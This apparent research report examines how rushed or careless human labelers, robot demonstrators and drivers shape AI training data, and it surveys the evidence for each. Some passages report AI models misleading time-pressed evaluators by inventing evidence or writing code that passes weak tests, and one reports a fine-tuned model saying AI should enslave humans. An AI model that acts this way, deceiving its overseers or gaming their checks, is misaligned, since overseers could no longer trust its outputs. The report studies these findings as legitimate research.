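The researchers then examined 44 PRISM cases in which an annotator had given different scores to identical exchanges. They judged that 25 showed no real preference, such as one person's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for a routine reply to "Hello." Another 14 involved preferences that the annotator seemed to form on the spot, depending on which consideration came to mind. One reflected a real but unsettled opinion. The other four looked like mistakes in doing the task. In one of these, an annotator gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that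 merely repeated the user's words, and the 47 suggests careless reading. The categories are hard to separate, though, because an annotator with no opinion about a greeting and one who isn't paying attention could give the same scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how consistently each annotator rated the harmfulness of prompts by comparing how much the ratings varied within a topic, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across randomly chosen prompts. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did. In a simulation that drew five annotators at a time, removing the less consistent half changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

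That is a large effect, but it may have little to do with carelessness. The measure counts any variation within a topic as inconsistency, and a topic can contain both mild and severe requests. Suppose one annotator gives a question about preventing self-harm a 10 and a request for methods a 90, while another gives both a 90. The first annotator has made a sensible distinction but is rated less consistent and has a lower average. The appendix also reports that the verdict changes for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of the annotators votes, and for 11 when only the less consistent half does. It does not compare these results with removing a random half, which would also change some close verdicts.

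Asking people to explain their choices may not reveal weak preferences. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI answers and then justified each choice. Four times per person, the page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. People failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One person chose an accurate explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped-in answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, as specific and accurate.

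When people missed a swap, they wrote about as much to justify the swapped choice as they did for their real choices, and took about as long. They may still have made their original choices carefully and soon forgotten them. But the experiment suggests that a fluent explanation is weak evidence that someone chose a label carefully.

### Telling honest disagreement from carelessness

Many labels counted as wrong may not be wrong, which is the main objection to counting them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used Anthropic dataset, are noisy. Other studies have reported rates of 19–37% for crowd workers on another set of questions. These figures can include honest differences of opinion as well as slips, so they don't measure carelessness.

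In the Setswana tweets, most disagreements were between "negative" and "neutral." The researchers attribute many of these to indirect political criticism, which a careful reader could label either way. They recommend keeping such disagreements in the data and addressing only those caused by fatigue or scheduling.

Repeating items helps distinguish differences in values from guessing. Suppose one annotator prefers a warm reply to a grieving user and another prefers practical advice. If each makes the same choice a week later, and again when the answers appear in the opposite order, they probably have different values. If their choices change at random, they may be guessing. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest rewording the item and checking whether the annotator takes a similar position on related items.

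Tests that repeat the same questions miss annotators who consistently follow a lazy rule, such as always picking the longer answer. To catch that rule, a study needs pairs in which the longer answer is plainly worse. Repetition also misses annotators who misunderstand the instructions in the same way every time. Interviews may reveal that one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

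An annotator whose choices change may not be careless. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and rated clear-cut items reliably. It also varied more between topics than between people, and demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of it. This makes a small group of bad annotators an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out lapses that affect everyone, especially on hard questions.

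A better test would randomly assign the same people to short and long sessions, or to generous and tight deadlines, and include repeated items in both. Real differences of opinion between annotators should persist across conditions. If people judge repeated items less consistently under pressure, or if everyone starts to favor longer answers, the pressure is the likely cause.

### Putting errors into the data on purpose

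Researchers usually measure the effect of bad labels by reversing some of the labels in an ordinary dataset. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, did this with four public datasets and four sizes or versions of reward model. With 30% of labels reversed, 14 of the 16 combinations kept at least 88% of their best accuracy. They concluded that performance holds up until 30–40% of labels are wrong.

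Keeping 88% of its accuracy makes a reward model sound more robust than it is, because guessing is right half the time. A model that is 70% accurate with the original labels would fall to about 62%, losing about 40% of its advantage over guessing.

Shen and colleagues also found that the reward models became less confident as errors increased, with their predictions moving toward 50–50, as the Bradley–Terry formula implies.

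In Wu's tests of two reward models trained on HH-RLHF, reversing about 16% of labels halved the average gap between scores in the smaller model, while the larger one required about 33%. These results are roughly in line with the earlier worked example, where a 20% error rate nearly halved the gap. Accuracy was a weak indicator of labeling errors, falling by only 0.9 percentage points in the smaller model when 10% of labels were wrong.

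The more labels Wu reversed at random, the more closely the reward model's scores followed the length of the answer, an effect the simple theory leaves out. The correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.39 when half the labels were reversed. So a reward model that can learn little from its labels may rely on length instead, even if no annotator preferred longer answers.

The effect also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the clearest preferences, the reward models still worked fairly well, but reversing the 30% with the closest preferences nearly destroyed the signal. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found something similar in existing data, where the 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences made a reward model worse. Reversing those labels improved it, which suggests that many had been wrong.

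Wu's test exaggerates the damage that tired annotators are likely to do. They probably make more mistakes on close pairs, but even someone who guesses gets about half of those right, while Wu reversed every one.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) compared random and systematic errors in labels that record how strongly an annotator prefers an answer. The systematic errors moved the strength by one level, as if annotators kept writing "much better" when they meant "better." A reward model trained on these labels scored 0.81–0.85 on a standard test, compared with 0.84 for clean labels. The score on the safety questions fell from 0.90 but stayed at or above 0.74 under every type of error except completely random labels.

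This result is reassuring about annotators who exaggerate, but it provides little evidence about a shortcut that annotators share, which changes which answer wins as well as the margin. To test that, an experiment would need to reverse labels only where a hurried person would choose the wrong answer, for example where the unsafe answer is longer and better formatted, and then measure whether the reward model scores unsafe answers higher than safe ones.

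### From bad labels to a worse language model

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measured how errors in preference data affect the language model trained on them. The researchers treated a large scoring model's preferences as correct, then corrupted between 5% and 50% of them. They trained a small language model on this data using direct preference optimization, a method that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. They then counted how often the scoring model preferred the small model's answers after training to its answers before.

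Moderate errors did limited harm. Each additional 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the error rate was below 30%, and by 20–30 points when it was above 40%. Training still improved the model slightly when 45% of the preferences were wrong, but made it worse when 50% were wrong.

Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of error, two of which fell mostly on close pairs, and found little difference between their effects. This seems to contradict Wu's finding that errors on close pairs are especially harmful. The results probably differ because Gao and colleagues made the labels on close pairs unpredictable, whereas Wu made them consistently wrong. If so, annotators who guess when they are tired do less damage than annotators who all use the same bad rule.

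Training with a separate reward model can also go wrong in ways that are hard to see. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), a language model trained with a clean reward model won 74% of comparisons on helpfulness, while one trained with a noisy reward model won 49%. In a related simulation, the model trained with the noisy reward model gave worse answers late in training and moved further from its starting point.

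Wu had the corrupted reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, rather than using them to train a language model. The models trained with half the labels reversed chose no better than random, as judged by the clean reward model. Their own scores for the chosen answers still rose as the number of candidates grew. This happens with any scorer, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of 8, but a developer who watched only those scores would think the answers were steadily improving.

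These three experiments measured general quality or helpfulness, so they don't show how many wrong labels it takes to make a model dangerous.

### Evaluators with three minutes to decide

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a trained language model's output under time pressure. 35 people judged answers to reading questions, and 10 students judged computer programs. The readers had three minutes per question, although the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. The programmers had ten minutes. Everyone earned more for correct judgments.

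The researchers trained language models with RLHF and compared how often people approved wrong answers before and after.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41% | 65% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

The models became much more convincing but hardly any more accurate. On the reading questions, they learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers. On the programming task, they wrote harder-to-read code that passed the evaluators' tests but still contained errors.

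The experiment doesn't show that hurried annotators caused this, because the timed evaluators judged only the finished models and their ratings weren't used in training. One of the reading rewards came from people who had worked without a time limit. Every evaluator had a time limit, so it's also unclear how many wrong answers they would have caught with more time.

The programming task is more relevant here. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues noticed that evaluators usually checked a program with only two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to pass those tests without getting better at the task.

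Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the reading experiment. The training software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. After they fixed these faults and switched to a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the misleading behavior did not appear.

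Chandna and colleagues reran only the version with general chatbot preferences. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or the programming experiment, though they found that the software had also cut off roughly a third of the programming problem descriptions. The original result is therefore weak evidence about normal RLHF. If anything, it shows what happens when a judge lacks information, and such a judge can look the same as one who doesn't bother to read.

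The table below shows which parts of the chain each experiment tested.

| Experiment | Source of the label errors | Reward model or classifier tested? | Language model tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eckman and colleagues | Real annotators, different screens | Yes, a classifier | No |
| Beck and colleagues | Real people checking suggestions | No | No |
| Ghafouri and colleagues | Real annotators, consistent or not | No | No |
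| Shen and colleagues | Artificial | Yes | No |
| *Beyond Binary Preferences* | Artificial | Yes, including safety | No |
| Wu | Artificial | Yes | Partly; chose among existing answers |
| Gao and colleagues | Artificial | Not needed | Yes, quality only |
| Wen and colleagues | A reward that imitated evaluators' simple tests (programming task) | Compared with human judgments | Yes, accuracy and human approval |

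### Flawed written answers

Annotators also write example answers, and mistakes in these can affect a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the danger. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to programming about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in January 2026.

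In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI saw the same effect after training models on wrong advice in areas such as health and law. When they mixed wrong answers with correct ones, broad misbehavior appeared once 25% to 75% of the examples were wrong, depending on the subject. A few hundred good examples were enough to undo most of it.

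These findings make careless writing look more dangerous, because a bad answer about medicine might affect how a model behaves elsewhere. But AI models wrote most of the flawed examples, following instructions to do so. People's mistakes would probably be rarer and more varied, and many would be mixed in with correct answers by the same person.

The apparent motive behind an answer may matter too. When Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same code no longer caused broad misbehavior. The model seems to have learned something from the setting about what kind of assistant would give such an answer. A writer who forgets to check a drug dose may leave fewer signs of bad intent than an assistant that hides a security flaw, although the wrong health advice in the OpenAI study had a broad effect without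 involving sabotage. A direct test would train one model on answers people wrote under a tight deadline and another on answers the same people wrote with time to check, keeping the natural rate of mistakes in both.

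## Reports from labeling and robot data-collection workplaces

Many annotators and robot operators work with short time limits, pay tied to output, and little training, which are the conditions an experiment on careless data would have to create. The evidence comes from interviews, internal documents, a worker survey and company statements, and there is more of it for annotators than for robot operators. Much of it comes from people who were willing to talk to a reporter or a union, so it is better evidence that these conditions exist than of how common they are.

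### Time limits, pay and training

The union Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. More than half of the workers who get estimated completion times for tasks felt that the estimates are often too short for accurate work. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly get tasks they aren't adequately trained for, so some of their errors may not be careless. The union campaigns for these workers and the sample is small, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the general picture.

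The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at the computer waiting for tasks to appear, and only 30% of respondents were paid for that time. Someone who works 29 paid hours and waits 8 unpaid ones earns $11.76 an hour overall, which is a reason to rush once tasks appear.

Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* summarizes the Guardian's 2025 reporting on GlobalLogic, a contractor that hired thousands of US raters to work on Google's AI at $16 to $21 an hour. One rater described pressure to work faster while she was handling answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She imagined a patient sitting in a car, searching for the text she was editing.

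Google replied that raters' feedback helps it measure how well its systems work but does not "directly impact our algorithms or models." If so, a rushed rating wouldn't train the model to give a bad answer, but it could still lead Google to believe that a bad answer was fine. Workers at two other Google contractors, Appen and Accenture, made similar complaints in 2023. They told Bloomberg that they reviewed answers from the chatbot Bard at great speed for as little as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

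For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, reporters contacted more than 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed more than 50. Most of the reporting concerns Outlier, a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI. Tasks are timed. When time runs out, workers can abandon the task or continue at a lower rate of pay, and on some projects they get nothing if they also exceed the overtime limit. One teacher with a PhD spent two hours reworking a document and fixed one of the two problems the system had flagged, but couldn't find the other before time ran out and faced earning nothing. Outlier replied to the reporters but did not answer their specific questions.

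Training was often unpaid too. Over three months, one British contractor spent 36 hours on paid work and 12 on unpaid training, which lowered their effective wage from $15 to $11.25 an hour. Workers who aren't paid to read instructions have a reason to skim them.

Some annotators earn even less. A Venezuelan annotator in Colombia told AFP that she earns 5 to 25 US cents per task across five platforms (*Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work*, 2025). An official of a Kenyan labelers' association described people working up to 20 hours a day. Scale AI told AFP that it makes its pay bands clear and pays at least the minimum wage wherever it operates.

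### When a shortcut pays

Piece rates reward shortcuts whenever reviewers fail to catch enough of them. Suppose careful work takes time $t_c$ per item and always passes review, while a shortcut takes time $t_s$ and passes with probability $q$. If every accepted item pays the same, the shortcut earns more per hour when

$$q>\frac{t_s}{t_c}$$

A worker who writes online as Verka reports earning 3 cents for each accepted prompt ranking. Reading carefully for two minutes per item earns 90 cents an hour, while skimming for 20 seconds per item earns up to $5.40. Here $t_s/t_c$ is one-sixth, so skimming pays better unless reviewers reject more than five items in six. Reviewers would struggle to reject that many even if the worker guessed, because a guess between two answers agrees with the reviewer about half the time.

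The threat of losing the job changes this calculation, but less when the job is about to end anyway. A screenwriter whose essay Longreads features was hired for and fired from seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, said in response that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible when projects change.

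Hourly pay removes the direct reward for finishing more items, but a time limit can still reward rushing. Suppose a one-hour task pays $15, and after 55 minutes the annotator has a finished draft that needs another 15 minutes of fact-checking. Submitting it immediately earns $15, while checking it first earns a little more at best and, on the strictest projects, risks the whole $15.

Some people work for free instead of taking the shortcut, which keeps their work careful but hides the problem from whoever set the limit.

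### Monitoring that discourages reading

The reporter Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers in 2026 for The Verge and New York Magazine. 凤凰网 published the investigation in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Most of the workers asked him to use false names because they feared retaliation. Nearly all said that as a project went on, the requirements grew, the time limits shrank and the pay fell.

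One of them, a television writer called Chris in the article, worked for Mercor while a program named Insightful tracked everything he did on his computer and timed his work to the second. If he went a few minutes without typing, he got a message asking whether he had been working, and he could lose pay for time the software classed as unproductive. He saw colleagues mention in the group chat that a hard task had run over its limit, then noticed the next day that they were gone.

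Chris began turning the software off while he read the instructions, to look faster. When he ran past the limit, he stopped the clock and finished the task unpaid. His recorded times therefore made the limit look reasonable, which could encourage a manager to shorten it again.

The companies say they need such software to record hours accurately and to stop annotators from cheating by using AI. But the software measures typing, and much of careful annotation is reading. An annotator who spends four minutes searching a long answer for the one dangerous step can seem idle, and less productive than someone who picks the longer answer at a glance and types a quick justification.

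### Annotators who hand the work to AI

In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reports that data companies have dismissed several contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI to do the work. Cox spoke to three people working on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. Contractors on one project read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and critique the replies, checking among other things that ChatGPT isn't too sycophantic.

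Other contractors review this work and look for signs of AI use, including repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and very fast completion. One document forbids reviewers to use detection software, which it calls unreliable. It tells them to judge the overall pattern and not to explain their suspicions, because people who know the signs can hide them.

The article gives no count of dismissals and no estimate of how many people use AI undetected. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, and according to one document, OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the three contractors had worked for Mercor, which told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

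Even a count of dismissals would not answer the question, because reviewers may accuse some innocent people and probably catch the clumsiest users most often. A retail specialist in Dzieza's investigation asked two chatbots to help write questions that would defeat an AI model. She then asked another to check whether the result sounded machine-written and, if so, to make it sound more human. She started doing this after the time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half.

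AI-generated preference labels can be about as good as human ones, as Lambert notes, and developers use them openly. They cause harm when the developer believes a person made the judgment. If a contractor asks ChatGPT whether one of ChatGPT's own replies is too flattering, any flattery the model misses is recorded as approved by a human. Comparing that label with those of other contractors who did the same thing would appear to confirm the approval.

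A fourth contractor, who has worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox they had rated answers at random or deliberately chosen the worst one. This is sabotage rather than carelessness, but a developer who sees only the labels can't easily tell the difference. One person doing this in a large group has little effect.

### Expert criteria and AI judges

Data companies increasingly sell rubrics, which are written grading criteria. An expert writes a difficult request, an ideal answer, and a checklist of what a good answer must contain. *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) compares this to designing a bar exam, since developers use rubrics to both train and evaluate models. Mercor's chief executive explains why AI laboratories need rubrics more than raw text in *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* (Conversations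 with Tyler).

Companies use rubrics to extend automatic grading to new fields. Dzieza explains that software can test whether a program runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so companies pay professionals to write rubrics instead.

A rubric has a safety advantage over a preference label because other people can read it. If an expert forgets to require a warning, a reviewer can notice the omission. Companies already pay some workers to grade other people's rubrics.

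But an omission from a rubric that no one catches does more harm than a careless label, because the same rubric is used to grade every answer to a question and there are no careful annotators to outvote the mistake. Suppose a rubric for a question about a painkiller should have ten criteria worth one point each, nine on clarity and completeness and one on the maximum daily dose. The expert writing it is in a hurry and leaves out the dose. An answer that recommends a dangerous dose can now score nine out of nine, while a safe answer that misses one clarity criterion scores eight.

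AI feedback, in which a model judges the answers, doesn't fix this. An AI judge won't skim answers because it is tired, but it will apply the same incomplete rubric to thousands of them. Without a rubric, it uses its own standards, and Bista's warning about the biases of AI judges applies.

So expert criteria move the problem to an earlier stage, where fewer people make decisions that each matter more. This would be an improvement if those people had enough time. Some are very well paid, and Mercor pays poets $150 an hour. But the specialist whose limit fell to three and a half hours was doing this kind of expert work. Another Mercor contractor, Katya, enjoyed her first rubric project. A later one was nearly identical but paid $8 an hour less, and she also had to write questions the model would get wrong, in the same amount of time.

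### People who record movements for robots

Robot demonstrators describe different pressures. The most detailed account is *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”*, an October 2026 article from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 (TMTPost). TMTPost interviewed the leader of a data-collection team and four people who record demonstrations. Five current and former Tesla workers described a similar job in Business Insider's 2025 report *Inside the glass-walled Tesla lab where workers train the Optimus robot*. Tesla did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment.

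| Job | Time at work | Required each day | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chores with handheld grippers, Shanxi | 8 hours, six days a week | 3 hours of usable footage, 85% accuracy | 120 yuan a day, 135 for nights |
| Chores, then labeling parcels, Guangzhou | Not given | Targets for hours worked and for usable footage | 100 yuan a day, later 150 |
| Filming chores at home, Chongqing | 3 to 5 hours | 3 to 4 hours of usable footage | About 5,000 yuan a month |
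| Copying everyday motions, Tesla | 8 hours | 4 hours of usable footage | Up to $48 an hour, as advertised in 2024 |

The Tesla pay figure comes from job listings that Fortune (2024) reported. The Shanxi rate is under $3 an hour. People elsewhere who film chores at home earn about the same. Rest of World interviewed a mother in Shandong who records for six hours a day at 20 yuan ($3) an hour, and *From chopping vegetables to folding clothes, Indian workers are teaching AI-powered robots* (Devadasan) reports a similar rate for a woman in Chennai.

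These quotas mostly count minutes of footage, so they encourage different shortcuts than a piece rate does. An operator who owes three hours of usable video gains nothing by slamming a drawer, because a faster motion only makes a shorter clip. The operator does better to choose easy motions that pass review and avoid delicate ones that might need a retake. The resulting training data may include few examples of people handling fragile objects. Quotas that count clips do reward speed, and the Chongqing worker also described one of these, which required 50 recordings of making a bed at about three minutes each.

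Acceptance rules also affect how workers move. The workers describe checks on lighting, picture quality, body position and whether their hands stay in view, but none mentions a check for damage. A Nigerian medical student in Kim (2026), *The Gig Workers who are Training Humanoid Robots at Home*, moves slowly and carefully to keep his hands in view of the phone strapped to his forehead. A system like Oh's, which treats slow movement as a sign of danger, would wrongly infer danger from his pace.

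The Shanxi worker also noticed that some people's sloppy movements passed review, which left room to slack off. Her employer had shortened its two-day training and expected newcomers to perform like experienced staff after one day, so some of the sloppiness may have come from inexperience.

Fatigue is a common complaint. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes an operator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. A data collector in Guangzhou had to take regular breaks because his battery lasted only two hours, until the company supplied power packs that let him work for more than four hours without stopping. An operator in Beijing had a better schedule, with 15 minutes of rest after every 45 minutes of work, but people in the Maniformer team's tests typically became uncomfortable in a headset well before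 45 minutes.

At Tesla, data collectors wore cameras and a backpack that together weighed 30 to 40 pounds. One former worker reported a back injury that led to medical leave, and three people described severe motion sickness from controlling the robot through a headset. The company graded workers on the quality and quantity of their footage and could penalize them for poor positioning. It cut dozens of data collectors after performance reviews in September 2025. To control quality, Tesla also gave workers detailed written instructions and paired them with a colleague who checked their movements.

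Some people don't know that they are demonstrating anything. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a worker packing aprons in an Indian textile factory who had worn a camera three times before a reporter told her that the footage would train robots. Until then, she had no reason to adapt her movements for a machine that would copy them. An employee of Objectways, the Indian company that collects such data, gave the example of steel plates, which people in India often eat from and can grip hard or even drop without harm. A robot that learned this grip, even from a careful worker, could smash a ceramic plate in an American kitchen.

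Much of the evidence most relevant to safety is missing. The accounts contain no figures on how often operators break things or whether they do so more often late in a shift. Pay per accepted recording is also poorly documented. The closest example is Verka's report of 50 cents for five minutes of cleaning video, or $6 per hour of footage.

### Following a habit into a model

The Beijing operator's account to TMTPost is the only one here in which a robot picked up a worker's habit. She sometimes closes the robot's gripper on nothing without meaning to, and she noticed that the trained robot's gripper twitched in the same way. Colleagues who started with their hands too high trained a robot that also started too high.

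These are her impressions, and a twitch can have other causes, such as a noisy policy. Both habits are harmless. Still, they fit the theory that a policy retains the behavior its demonstrators share, and they passed from person to robot in an ordinary workplace where nobody had introduced them on purpose.

None of these accounts traces a model's unsafe act back to a tired or hurried person's mistake. To do that, an investigator would need to know which examples shaped the act, who produced them, and how much time that person had. Outsiders have little chance of learning this because data companies usually identify projects by code name and refer to the developer only as "the client," and contracts forbid workers to discuss their work. Reviewers may also remove careless work before it reaches a model, so poor working conditions don't always lead to bad training data.

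## Deployed cars and coding assistants that learned from human habits

Tesla's driving software and AI coding assistants both learned from large records of ordinary human driving and coding. Both also do unsafe things that people do, such as rolling through stop signs or putting unchecked text into a database query. This resemblance alone doesn't show that the software learned the habit from people, and in the best-known driving case it did not.

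### The rolling-stop recall

In January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), could pass through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour without stopping. Engineers had designed the software to do this, so it did not learn the habit from the many drivers who do the same.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes "rolling stop" as a function with seven conditions. The driver had to turn it on in the settings. The car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 miles per hour, with good visibility and no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Every road entering the intersection needed a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. If any condition was not met, the car came to a complete stop.

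Tesla's rolling-stop function had an on-off switch and a list of conditions for its use, which a habit learned from recorded driving would not have. Tesla added the function in October 2020 and agreed to disable it after two meetings with NHTSA. The company knew of no crashes that the function had caused. The engineers may have been imitating human drivers, but if so, they chose to, and cleaner training data would not have prevented it.

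A second recall, in February 2023, covered 362,758 cars, and Fortune (2023) reports that incomplete stops were again among the listed problems. This recall also came before Tesla replaced its hand-written driving rules with a learned network. According to Fortune (2025), that change reached city driving in early 2024 and was complete by the end of September.

### Choosing which drivers to copy

Tesla's newer driving software learns from people. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said in a demonstration covered by InsideEVs that the old version had more than 300,000 lines of hand-written control code, while the new one has almost none and has no code defining a roundabout.

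Tesla intended its cars to copy good driving, not average driving. *Cars that learn from humans*, an excerpt from Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, quotes the engineer Dhaval Shroff as saying that Tesla used human data only when people "handled a situation well." Workers graded the videos, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do."

This selection should remove many blunders, but how well it works depends on what the graders count as good driving. Passengers give five stars for a smooth, prompt ride, and few would take off a star for a slow roll through an empty intersection. A grader who uses the same standard could approve the habit.

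Stop signs are an especially hard case because almost everyone fails to stop fully at them. During the same demonstration, the car slowed at a stop sign and drove over the painted line without halting. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said that only 0.5% of people fully stop. At that rate, 10,000 recordings of stop signs would contain about 50 full stops. A policy that stopped as often as the recorded drivers would do so once in 200 times, and one that always took the most common action would never stop.

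Among the driving cases, this one comes closest to showing that a system learned a habit from the people it copied. The software was a learned network, it made the same error as its demonstrators, and a Tesla executive cited data on how common the error was. However, the case involves only one stop in one demonstration, and Tesla has not published the clips that the network learned from.

Training a network to stop reliably takes more than collecting clips of the rare full stops. Drivers may come to a full stop mainly when another car is crossing, so a network trained on those clips might stop for the other car but still roll through when the road is clear.

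Tesla has since trained operators to provide driving demonstrations. In *Article 39*, a submission seeking exemptions from European driving rules, the company says that its network imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans." The operators had driven about 2 million miles in Europe.

The same submission includes tests in six European cities between June and November 2025. The software passed 2,516 of 2,707 stop-sign tests, or 93%, the second-lowest rate among 24 kinds of situation. A test counted as failed only if the safety driver intervened, and a slow roll through a stop sign can end before the driver brakes. If the testers had insisted on full stops, software that copied ordinary drivers would have failed nearly all of the tests. Tesla does not break down the 191 failures, so they could include rolling stops, missed signs and needless hesitation.

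A car can copy some bad habits from human drivers without being more dangerous than they are overall. Tesla reports 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on road type. The company acknowledges that it could not control for weather, traffic or time of day. People also choose when to use FSD and supervise it while it drives.

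### Speeding and red lights

Driving software could also learn to speed from people. Reuters (2026) interviewed nine former Tesla video labelers and a former Tesla engineer. Five of them said that FSD clips regularly showed speeding, and that engineers and others above them treated it as a low priority. One labeler described a car going 60 miles per hour in a 25 mph zone. Tesla did not respond to detailed questions from Reuters.

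The labelers annotated good and bad driving, so their judgments could affect what the system learned. Five of them described a harried workplace with shifting priorities, and they blamed constant turnover on monotonous work and low pay. These conditions could produce careless labels, but nobody in the article connects a particular label to a car's behavior. Even a careful labeler might have had little effect on speeding if managers considered it unimportant.

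Some of the speeding is a design choice. One employee said that Teslas regularly exceeded limits by 20 to 30 miles per hour after the company introduced a more aggressive mode called "Mad Max." In Europe, Tesla has asked permission for FSD to exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to keep up with traffic. Tesla examined 680 moments when the car was over the detected limit and found that the car was no faster than the median surrounding vehicle in 98% of them. A car that matches traffic this way reproduces other drivers' speeding even if its training data contain none.

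A newer complaint, a petition to NHTSA, alleges that Tesla's driverless taxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA opened a file on it in October 2026 (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The file covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and four incidents, with no crashes. It is not yet a defect investigation. NHTSA has until about January 21, 2027, to grant or deny the petition, according to Fred Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026).

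The largest inquiry into traffic violations began in October 2025 and covers about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, and a total of 23 injuries. Most reports involved cars that ran a red light or moved into an oncoming lane.

Human imitation is a weaker explanation here. People who run red lights usually speed up as the light changes, but at least some of the Teslas stopped completely and then drove into the intersection while the light was still red. Several incidents happened at a single intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that something about its layout or signals caused the errors. Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there.

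By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 reports filed under its crash-reporting order, and 4 media reports. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for crash timelines, software changes, and its view of the causes. None of the eleven requests specifically asks for the driving examples the software learned from, so Tesla's answers may explain what the software detected and did without showing where it learned the behavior.

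NHTSA extended Tesla's deadline for most of its answers to February 23, 2026, partly because the company still had 8,313 records to check by hand, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). The investigation was still active when Reuters published its report in May 2026. A separate inquiry, which concerns how FSD handles poor visibility rather than traffic violations, moved to a more advanced stage in March, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

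### Insecure code

The link to human examples is easier to study in code, because anyone can search public programs and many of their bugs have a recorded fix.

A coding model learns to continue a program the way similar programs continued. Suppose a login page looks up a visitor's name in a database. The quick way is to paste whatever the visitor typed into the database command, but this lets an attacker type a command of their own, a flaw called SQL injection. The safe way is to send the name separately, so the database treats it only as data. If most similar public programs used the quick way, a model that always picks the most common continuation will too.

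Not all of those programs were written carelessly. A tutorial may leave out security checks to keep an example short, and an old program may protect passwords with a method experts recommended when it was written.

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* by Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) was the first major test of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. They gave Copilot 89 programming tasks in which a well-known security flaw was possible, and about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. They chose risky tasks, so this doesn't mean that 40% of Copilot's ordinary output was insecure. Code already in the file also strongly affected what Copilot wrote. If the file contained an example of a database command, Copilot tended to write new commands that were as safe or unsafe as the example. Copilot can therefore repeat a programmer's own shortcut without any retraining.

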